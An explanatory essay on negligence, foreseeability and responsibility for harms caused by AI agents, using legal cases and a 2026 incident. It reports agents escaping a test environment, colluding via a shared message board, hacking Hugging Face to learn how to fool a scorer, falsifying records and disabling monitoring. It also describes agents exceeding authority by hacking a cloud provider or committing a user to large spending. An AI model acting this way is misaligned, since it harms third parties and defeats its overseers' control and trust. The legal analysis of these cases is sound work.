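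Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people should not be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, because they rely on their experience of other humans, whom AI systems imitate persuasively. Developers could learn much more by testing, but they have little incentive to look for evidence that someone may later use against them. The law partly corrects for this by considering what the defendant ought to have known, so a developer that skipped an obvious test cannot rely on its ignorance of what the test would have revealed.

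It is harder to say whose knowledge matters when software acts with nobody present. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and the trading firm B2C2. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could then no longer collect prices from other exchanges. The program normally placed most of the orders that kept the market supplied. With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.

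The best price came from B2C2's software. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running when the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, so it had to show that B2C2 had known the other side was mistaken. But no human at B2C2 had taken part in the trades, so four of the five judges considered what Boonen, the programmer, had known. As WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains, they asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he had set out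 to exploit this. They answered no to both questions, so Quoine was liable for breach of contract. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

The majority could examine the programmer's state of mind because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen had written the rule that set the price, but nobody wrote a rule that put the heart patient low on the list. *Quoine* leaves open whose state of mind a court should examine when the software is not deterministic and no human is involved at the time. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up that question.

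This gap matters less in negligence than in contract, where the doctrine of mistake depends on what somebody knew about a particular deal. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have anticipated in general, so they can find a developer negligent without finding that anyone had the particular act in mind.

In *Quoine*, the trial judge considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software, but the appeal judges also considered what he knew up to the moment of each contract. Negligence law supports a similar approach to agents that run for months. If a developer learns in March that its agent misranks patients and leaves it running in April, a court can judge that decision by what the developer knew in April.

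### The best case for the pessimists

The more careful doubts about whether negligence can handle AI rest on more than a confusion of acts with kinds of harm. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Curtis Karnow imagined programs from many makers combining across networks. The combination could cause harm even if each program worked as intended, so a court would find no particular maker whose carelessness caused it. According to Abungu's summary, Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that AI is useful because it finds patterns and solutions people would never think of. If even its creators cannot anticipate these, it is hard to see how a "reasonable person" could.

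Andrew Selbst (2020) focused on users, such as doctors who rely on a diagnostic tool. A doctor may know that the tool is sometimes wrong, but if she cannot understand its reasoning, she cannot tell which results to distrust. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whom Abungu also discusses, extend the worry to developers, who may not know which tests or safeguards would be enough. This objection is serious because foresight matters in negligence mainly as a guide to precaution, and knowing only that something will go wrong somewhere does little to help anyone prevent it.

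Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, replies that people constantly take risks without knowing which one will materialise. A surgeon can operate carelessly without knowing which patient will bleed. Herbosch sees relying on an AI system as the same sort of risk. The user can choose a tool suited to the task, check its results where possible, and decline to use it where a mistake would be too serious. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and he thinks the category is clear for current systems. A self-driving car may crash, and a diagnostic tool may misdiagnose. Gabriel Weil (2024), as Abungu reports, takes a similar view of proximate cause. He would have courts hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if they did not foresee the specific harm.

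Herbosch's answer works well for tools with one job. He assumes that current AI is "weak", meaning limited to specific tasks, and concedes that more capable systems might cause harm of a kind nobody expected. General-purpose agents have already made that assumption less reliable. An agent that can run commands, send messages and write programs might start with a surgery list and end up damaging another organisation's computers. The more an agent can do, the harder it is to list the kinds of harm it might cause. A developer or hospital that restricts the scheduling agent to a booking system makes its failures easier to anticipate, but also harder to call unforeseeable.

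### Opacity as something developers choose

Abungu argues that developers should not be able to use unpredictability as a defence, because they chose it. He draws on an idea from Selbst and two co-authors about abstraction, the engineering practice of defining a component by what goes in and what comes out. An engineer designing a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out. Somebody decided to leave the source of the water and beans out of that design.

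In Abungu's view, developers make the same sort of decision when they build on transformers, the complex neural networks behind modern language models. They could use simpler designs that people can read, such as decision trees or written rules, but these usually perform worse. Developers also choose to give a model autonomy. In reinforcement learning, they specify what earns a reward and let the model learn how to get it, so they can't predict how it will handle every situation. He argues that a company that gains from these choices should not escape liability by pointing to their known drawbacks.

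Abungu considers three replies. The first is that opacity comes from the nature of very complex systems, not from how engineers define them. He finds this persuasive but incomplete, since developers chose to work with such systems. The second is that AI companies cannot have ignored the problem, since they spend heavily on interpretability research. He answers that this research mostly tries to repair opacity after the fact and remains secondary to performance. The third is that using these methods must be reasonable because the whole industry uses them, but American courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

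Developers can choose transparent systems over opaque ones, but less often than Abungu suggests. A decision tree cannot read a referral letter written in ordinary language. For many tasks, the transparent alternative to an opaque agent is an older program that does less, or a person. The hospital could have kept its rule-based scheduling program, so the choice to use an opaque agent was the hospital's as well as the developer's. Having that choice also doesn't make any particular harm easier to foresee. Abungu's argument is a reason to make developers pay for harms they could not foresee, which is close to an argument for strict liability. He acknowledges that many of the reasons for strict liability apply here too, but uses them to support a more modest change to negligence.

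### How wide a category can be

Abungu would change the duty stage, because American judges can dismiss a claim there before a jury considers it. Courts would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. Misalignment means that the agent pursues something its developers or users did not intend. The plaintiff would not have to trace the injury to a particular design choice. The rule would not cover purely financial losses, and juries would still examine the facts at the breach and proximate cause stages.

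Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating had already criticised the removal of foreseeability from duty in a 2008 article on American tort law generally. They argued that it is unfair to require people to prevent injuries they could not foresee, and that the requirement would not make anyone more careful, because nobody can take precautions against something they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages. He also thinks a broad duty could encourage general precautions, such as more readable models, and would help victims get their claims heard.

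His point about the later stages answers much of the objection. A driver owes a duty to everyone on the road, including people she could not have identified beforehand, but she is not liable for every collision. His appeal to the interests of victims is weaker, because negligence law gives even a deserving victim nothing if the developer took every reasonable precaution. And a general duty would encourage the use of readable models only if courts were willing to find it careless to use unreadable ones.

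The proposal would be dangerous if courts applied the same broad category to proximate cause. Suppose the agent malfunctions by moving a healthy man's minor operation from morning to afternoon, and a tree falls on his car and injures him on the way to the hospital. If "injury from a malfunction" were the relevant kind of harm at every stage, his injury would count as foreseeable, even though nobody tests scheduling software to prevent injuries from falling trees. The category would exclude only financial loss and injuries with no link to the agent.

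A description of the harm can therefore be too narrow or too wide. One way to find the right level is to ask what a careful developer could have done with it beforehand:

| Description of the harm | Could the developer foresee it? | What could the developer do about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moved this patient down because of one odd line in the records | No | Nothing specific |
| The agent ranked an urgent patient too low, and the delay was fatal | Yes | Stop the agent from moving urgent cases without a doctor's approval |
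| The agent made a scheduling error and a patient was hurt | Yes | Test it more, without knowing what to look for |
| The agent malfunctioned and someone was hurt | Yes | Little, short of not releasing it |

The second description is the most useful because it identifies a danger regardless of how the error arose. This fits the rule in the *Third Restatement*, as Kowert quotes it, which limits liability to harms resulting from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. It also answers part of the pessimists' objection, because the developer did not need to predict the odd line in the records to see that urgent patients needed protection.

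If the agent injures people in a way unrelated to ranking, the harm may be foreseeable only when described in the broadest terms. Negligence is then a poor basis for liability, and Herbosch's concession about more capable systems becomes important.

### The heart patient's case in three kinds of state

Abungu runs his hospital example through the main American approaches to duty. Suppose the family sues the company that developed the model.

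When deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care, an Oregon court would in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. The claim would then go forward, and the parties would argue about whether the developer had been careful. Abungu sees no need to change this approach.

Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty, but a defendant can try to displace it with strong policy reasons. The developer might argue that AI saves lives in hospitals and that an open-ended duty would discourage companies from providing it. Abungu thinks that argument could succeed today. He would allow such exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security, and would leave the technology's social value to be weighed at later stages.

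New York courts look closely at the facts before recognising a duty, so the family would have to show at the outset that this scheduling error was a foreseeable consequence of what the developer did. The developer would reply that the error came from an interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data that no reasonable company could have predicted. A judge who agreed could end the case without a trial by granting summary judgment. Under Abungu's proposal, the judge would ask only whether the patient had suffered personal injury from the agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Because the patient had, a jury would hear the remaining questions.

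If the family can show that the developer owed a duty of care, it has a strong case on foreseeability in all of these states. At the assumed error rate of 1 list in 1,000, the developer can expect several such mistakes across its hospitals each week. A fatal delay is also the harm that makes a low ranking dangerous, which helps the family show proximate cause. The developer's best remaining defence is that it took reasonable care despite the risk.

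Abungu analyses only the developer's liability, but the family could also sue the hospital and the company that adapted the agent. The hospital clearly owes its patients a duty. What it could foresee depends partly on what the developer disclosed. If the hospital knew the error rate, it chose to run that risk by letting the list take effect before anyone read it. If the developer did not disclose the rate, the hospital could more reasonably argue that it did not foresee the harm, and the case against the developer would be stronger. In England a judge normally decides every stage of a negligence claim, so it matters less whether the court considers foreseeability under duty or later.

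### How one accident makes the next foreseeable

Foreseeability also changes as people learn from accidents. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after operations in 1947. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody in the profession knew this could happen, and the Court of Appeal found no negligence. Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". But a textbook had described the danger in 1951, and he said a hospital that did the same thing after that would be negligent.

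*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents. Published incidents now show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. The paper argues that anyone who puts an agent to work ought to know that such things happen, and can no longer excuse a particular act as unpredictable, because that unpredictability is part of the known risk. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 after the company's agents attacked another firm's systems, will test a related claim about a developer's safeguards.

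An incident does not make every later failure foreseeable. After the agent Ash wiped its email set-up to protect a secret, developers had reason to expect that agents might destroy data while trying to follow an instruction, but little reason to expect that one would misjudge how ill a patient was. A report of a triage program that ranked patients wrongly would be much better evidence of that risk, even if the program used different technology.

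Foreseeability also depends on who could be expected to have read the report. A company that builds agents should follow research on how they fail. A small hospital probably need not, unless the developer passes on a warning or the incident becomes widely known. This gives developers a reason to keep their own incidents quiet, since each one they publish could help a future plaintiff. To counter this, Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable. Developers could rebut the presumption by publishing what they know about their models and having outsiders test them on realistic tasks. A developer that kept its failures secret would then begin the case at a disadvantage.

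## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the claim that it was foreseeable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Both could be right, because California is talking about a kind of harm and OpenAI is talking about the particular way it happened.

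Most of what the public knows about the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI's own report. Independent investigators studied what the agents did during the attack but did not check that report. California still has to prove its allegations.

### The warning signs in May and June

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working break-in. Staff had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the agents all fetched software from the same internal store, using a shared login.

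In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the problem to training runs in May. An agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the store to ask other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time.

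On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the store. A security alarm the next day led staff to the message board, which they traced to the test. The on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. The store crashed on 4 July. After another alarm on 5 July, staff discovered the administrator break-in, took the store offline and blocked the flaws they had found. They restarted the tests on 7 July.

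OpenAI admits all of this. It adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the message board's significance, and that in hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### The attack and its discovery

On 8 July the agents found a new way to leave each other notes and get online. Two days later, one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, then began running their own commands on those servers. OpenAI reports that by 13 July the agents had run code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

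California says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face says it ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. California says that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company, days later. OpenAI's report describes a longer sequence. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably studying the same incident. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

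### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

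They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

The agents that turned to the board had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among these. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success. But they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up a scorer to check this, so the agents could simply have submitted the codes.

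OpenAI instead describes the motive as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think this mattered less, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. In their written reasoning, the agents also acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined anyway because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers. Written reasoning can mislead, but here the investigators could compare it with the messages and what the agents did next.

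OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed every important removal. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and found that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications by the agents. Nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but provides little evidence of what OpenAI should have noticed in May and June.

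### California's argument

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's case in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and blames human decisions. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws in computer networks and carry out attacks on their own, and that they behaved unpredictably and often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. He alleges that OpenAI nevertheless tested them without the usual protections, in an environment they could break out of, and ignored or missed signs that they had done so.

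Bonta adds that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian's report of that figure does not explain what the incidents were. Unless OpenAI knew about the incidents before the July attack, they do not help to show that it could have foreseen the attack.

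| California's allegation | OpenAI's account | Independent finding | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew that its models take destructive and deceptive steps to finish tasks | Says that cheating by models is an old problem, which it has studied for years | Agents cheated and tried to deceive the scorer in July; nothing on what OpenAI knew earlier | The kind of harm was foreseeable |
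| OpenAI removed protections during testing | Admits this, and says that it was necessary to measure full ability | None on whether the remaining safeguards were adequate | The kind of harm was foreseeable |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape | Admits that staff saw signs in May, June and early July, but says that leaders missed their significance | Almost none, because the records start too late | The kind of harm was foreseeable, and perhaps something close to this attack |
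| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | Admitted this privately, according to California | None | The kind of harm was foreseeable, if the incidents came first |

California has a strong case that this kind of harm was foreseeable. Testing hacking agents in an environment they can escape is dangerous because they may hack someone outside it, which is what happened. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

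The specific act was much harder to foresee. Hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 agents would break into another company to learn about a check that did not exist. One of the independent investigators later wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But negligence law generally does not require a defendant to foresee the exact chain of events, so an expert's surprise is only a limited defence.

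Earlier warning signs made the attack more foreseeable. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents in this same test work together and take over the store that was supposed to help contain them. In May, agents in other training runs had used exposed Hugging Face logins, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. If anyone at OpenAI noticed this at the time, Hugging Face was also a more foreseeable target.

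Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so it would probably not help OpenAI much to argue that its leaders did not know what the on-call staff knew.

### OpenAI's answer

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it weakens any claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had too. Pusateri also pointed to steps OpenAI has taken since, such as publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards.

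The technical report contains a better defence. OpenAI attributes the attack to impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The agents also exploited undiscovered flaws in the store, which OpenAI could hardly have repaired. But the test was meant to measure how well agents find and exploit flaws, so OpenAI had reason to expect that they might find one in the software around them. It had also trained the main model involved to be persistent, and some of its staff had already seen the message board.

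OpenAI defends the missing protections by arguing that a test of hacking ability would not work if filters blocked the hacking. However, it later checked records of the attack with a review tool it offers to customers, and found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI could perhaps have let the agents attempt the exercises while using software to monitor for attacks on anything else.

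### Why the state did not sue for negligence

California accuses OpenAI of public nuisance and unfair competition. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as clean air or a safe road, and public officials can ask a court to end it. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or deceptive. California does not have to prove, as a negligence claimant would, that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care and injured it by breaching that duty.

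Foresight still matters in a public nuisance case, but as knowledge of the hazard. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was hazardous. They did not have to know which children it would poison. California can similarly use what OpenAI knew about its models, but it must also show a danger to the public at large, not just to one company. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet.

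The deception claim depends even less on predicting what agents will do. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure test environments and robust monitoring but did not provide them. A court can compare those promises with what OpenAI's staff did without deciding whether anyone could have foreseen the attack.

The state also wants to stop a continuing danger, so events after July can support its case. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That disclosure may persuade a judge that the danger remains, though it cannot show what OpenAI foresaw in July.

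Bonta is asking for civil penalties, court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, and the surrender of profits from the practices he considers risky. None of this would compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI would not automatically be liable in negligence if California won, and a future claimant could still argue that the attack was foreseeable if California lost.

### The private suit

A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI on 29 September, also under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it broke California's computer-crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing someone's computers without permission.

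LASST also invokes a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is harder to prove than that it should have foreseen an attack. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The agents wrote that their conduct was out of bounds, but LASST will probably need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew. The on-call team's decision on 27 June to let the test continue is therefore likely to be important.

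LASST must also show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted a similar kind of injury in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the attack a serious incident but says the suit is "completely without merit".

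California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Bonta now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, asked a court on 28 September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

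Hugging Face is the obvious party to bring a negligence claim. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and make a $100 million commitment, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action.

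## Whether anyone is responsible when no person made the decision

Nobody decided to move the heart patient down the surgery list, and some philosophers would say that nobody is to blame. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems unfair to hold any person responsible because nobody could predict or control the machine that caused it.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control it. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither could have predicted, so Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be blamed. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

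Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. Sparrow thought that blaming the programmers, who built the aircraft to make its own choices, would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose the target, and Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's complaint that officers would sometimes answer for "actions over which they had no control". No one can punish the aircraft either, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because he held that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it.

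Both arguments rest on three claims: people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, nobody can foresee or control what a learning machine does, and the machine itself cannot be blamed.

### Whether choosing to deploy is enough

People are often responsible for events they could not control at the time. A driver who falls asleep and hits a cyclist has no control over the car at that moment, but we blame her because she set off knowing she was tired. A hospital that lets an agent rearrange surgery overnight has similarly chosen to give up control. On this view, deploying the agent was itself a decision, and whoever made it can be held responsible for the results.

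This reply works only if deploying the agent was a bad decision. Suppose the hospital had tested the agent thoroughly, found that it made fewer mistakes than the clerks, and had good reason to think urgent patients were safe. Then the hospital was right to use it, and still no one is to blame for the death. Perhaps no one needs to be, since surgeons also lose patients in operations they were right to perform, and people call those deaths misfortunes rather than gaps in responsibility.

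It is harder to call the bombing of surrendering soldiers a misfortune, because it looks like something a wrongdoer did. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that this view is incoherent, because a weapon that makes genuine decisions must be responsible for them, and if it makes none, the decisions belong to the people who built and used it.

Developers can know how often and in what ways an agent fails, and they control its permissions, so the claim that nobody has foresight or control is also too strong. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies already divide responsibility through the chain of command. One officer approves a weapon, another decides where to use it, and each can answer for their own decision. But each person's share may look too small to deserve much blame.

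The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that nobody could have a reason to punish a machine. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that an AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the threat of losing them could deter it from causing harm whether or not it can suffer. But deterrence is only part of the purpose of blame, and it would not give the family anyone who understood the harm they had done.

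### Blame and the duty to pay

A person can have a legal duty to pay without deserving any blame. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. She was doing her best, but the Court of Appeal held her liable because she had not driven as well as a competent driver would. Lord Denning accepted that she was not morally at fault, but he thought the loss should fall on her, partly because she was insured.

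Even if Matthias and Sparrow are right about blame, the family might receive compensation. A legislature can assign the loss to whoever profited from the risk or could most easily have reduced it. Criminal liability is harder to impose without blame, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. Negligence doesn't require moral guilt, but if everyone took reasonable care, the family gets nothing unless a rule of strict liability applies.

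### Blaming the nearest person

People trying to avoid a responsibility gap can make the opposite mistake of blaming whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

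One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators even though their instruments had misled them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at hand-flying at high altitude before they had to do it in an emergency.

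A hospital could create a crumple zone while trying to improve safety. Suppose that after the heart patient's death, managers make the night nurse sign the new list every morning. She has five minutes to check dozens of changes, gets no reasons for them, and has no authority to reopen a slot that other software has already given away. If another patient dies, she will be easy to blame because she signed the list, even though her signature did almost nothing to protect the patient.

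### Who knew and who could act

In *Locating fault for AI harms*, Fraser and Suzor (2025) try to avoid both mistakes. According to Reed and colleagues, Fraser and Suzor argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it had knowledge and control at the same time. AI supply chains tend to separate the two, since the hospital knows its patients but only the developer can retrain the model.

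Fraser and Suzor's solution is to stop looking for the technical cause of a single bad output. They treat the hazard as a set of conditions, including what the system allows people to do, where they use it and how they organise the work around it. It is often easier to find someone who knew about one of these conditions and could have changed it. In the hospital example, the conditions might be these:

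| Condition that made the death possible | Who could have changed it | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes ranks urgent patients too low | The developer | How often this happens across all its customers |
| The agent can move urgent patients without approval | The company that adapted it for hospitals | That a low ranking can kill |
| The new list takes effect before anyone reads it | The hospital | That no staff check the list overnight |

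This approach makes the accident look much more preventable, but it does not settle how much each party should pay. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulated firms such as banks, would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible. They would also consider what the others in the chain contributed to the risk, what those parties knew, and how far they could have prevented the harm.

### What California's AB 316 forbids

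A defendant might make the simpler argument that the AI caused the harm. Monash Lens' *The rise of the ‘machine defendant’* warns that companies could say an AI's unexpected actions broke the chain of causation between their own conduct and the harm. California has banned one version of this defence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which LASST invoked against OpenAI, bars any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*.

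If the family sued in California, the scheduling agent's developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The law expressly allows any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability and evidence that someone else was at fault. The developer could therefore still argue that no reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of error, that the patient would have died anyway, or that the hospital had ignored a warning.

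The forbidden argument may be hard to separate from the permitted one about foreseeability, because both rely on the agent having done something its maker did not choose. The most natural reading is that the agent's autonomy is not an excuse in itself, but its behavior still counts as evidence. Courts will have to work out the boundary between the two arguments.

AB 316 also creates no new duty of care or right to sue, so an injured person must still prove every element of a claim. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that the law does not specify how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. Because it applies to anyone who used the AI, a private person whose AI assistant causes harm loses the same defence as the company that built it.

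### Why nobody is vicariously liable for software

If a human clerk had carelessly moved the heart patient down the list, the hospital would be vicariously liable for her mistake. In English law, it would not be vicariously liable if an AI agent made the same mistake, because another legal person has to be liable first, as Mishcon de Reya explain.

A firm that replaces its clerks with an agent could therefore become less exposed to claims, even if the agent makes the same mistakes. Patients have some protection from this because hospitals owe them a non-delegable duty. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

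Such duties are rare. They may arise in schools, prisons and care homes, but a shop does not normally owe one to a passer-by knocked down by its delivery robot. They also usually lead to liability only if whoever performed the task was careless. The Taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable even if it had been careful in deciding to use the AI. The outcome is less clear if nobody, including the developer, was careless.

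Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does when running autonomously.

Some American scholars would extend employers' liability to AI by analogy. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) examines this possibility alongside other existing tort rules. Yao borrows the distinction between a "detour", in which an employee departs slightly from the job and the employer is still liable, and a "frolic", in which the employee goes off on personal business.

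One of Yao's cases shows how hard it can be to draw this line for an agent. In early 2026 Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to spend that much. Yao would use the log of their exchanges to find where the agent departed from the task Heyneman had given it.

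One weakness of the analogy is that a victim can sue an employee on a frolic, who is still personally liable for the harm he does, but cannot sue an AI agent. This is why Yao would also use product liability against the developer.

### Singapore's case of Alice and the midnight booking

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in May 2026, tests existing law on a case in which everyone seems to have been careful. A working group of more than 20 people, mostly lawyers, discussed the case. They came from government, universities, law firms, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

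In the case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by Company Y. She tells it to ask her before it buys anything or does anything with serious consequences. She later asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, but Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get them. This disrupts Z's business and exposes other customers' data, which thieves use to steal some of those customers' identities. The agent recognised in its written reasoning that it should consult Alice, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

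It is hard to hold anyone liable in negligence. Alice gave a sensible instruction, and if the written reasoning is accurate, a better one would not have helped, because the agent disregarded the one it had. The company that supplied the browser tool can say the tool worked as intended. Z had taken its industry's normal security measures. The model's developer and Company Y should have tested whether the agent followed instructions and obeyed the law, but even good testing might have missed this behaviour. The group accepted that the hacking could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care.

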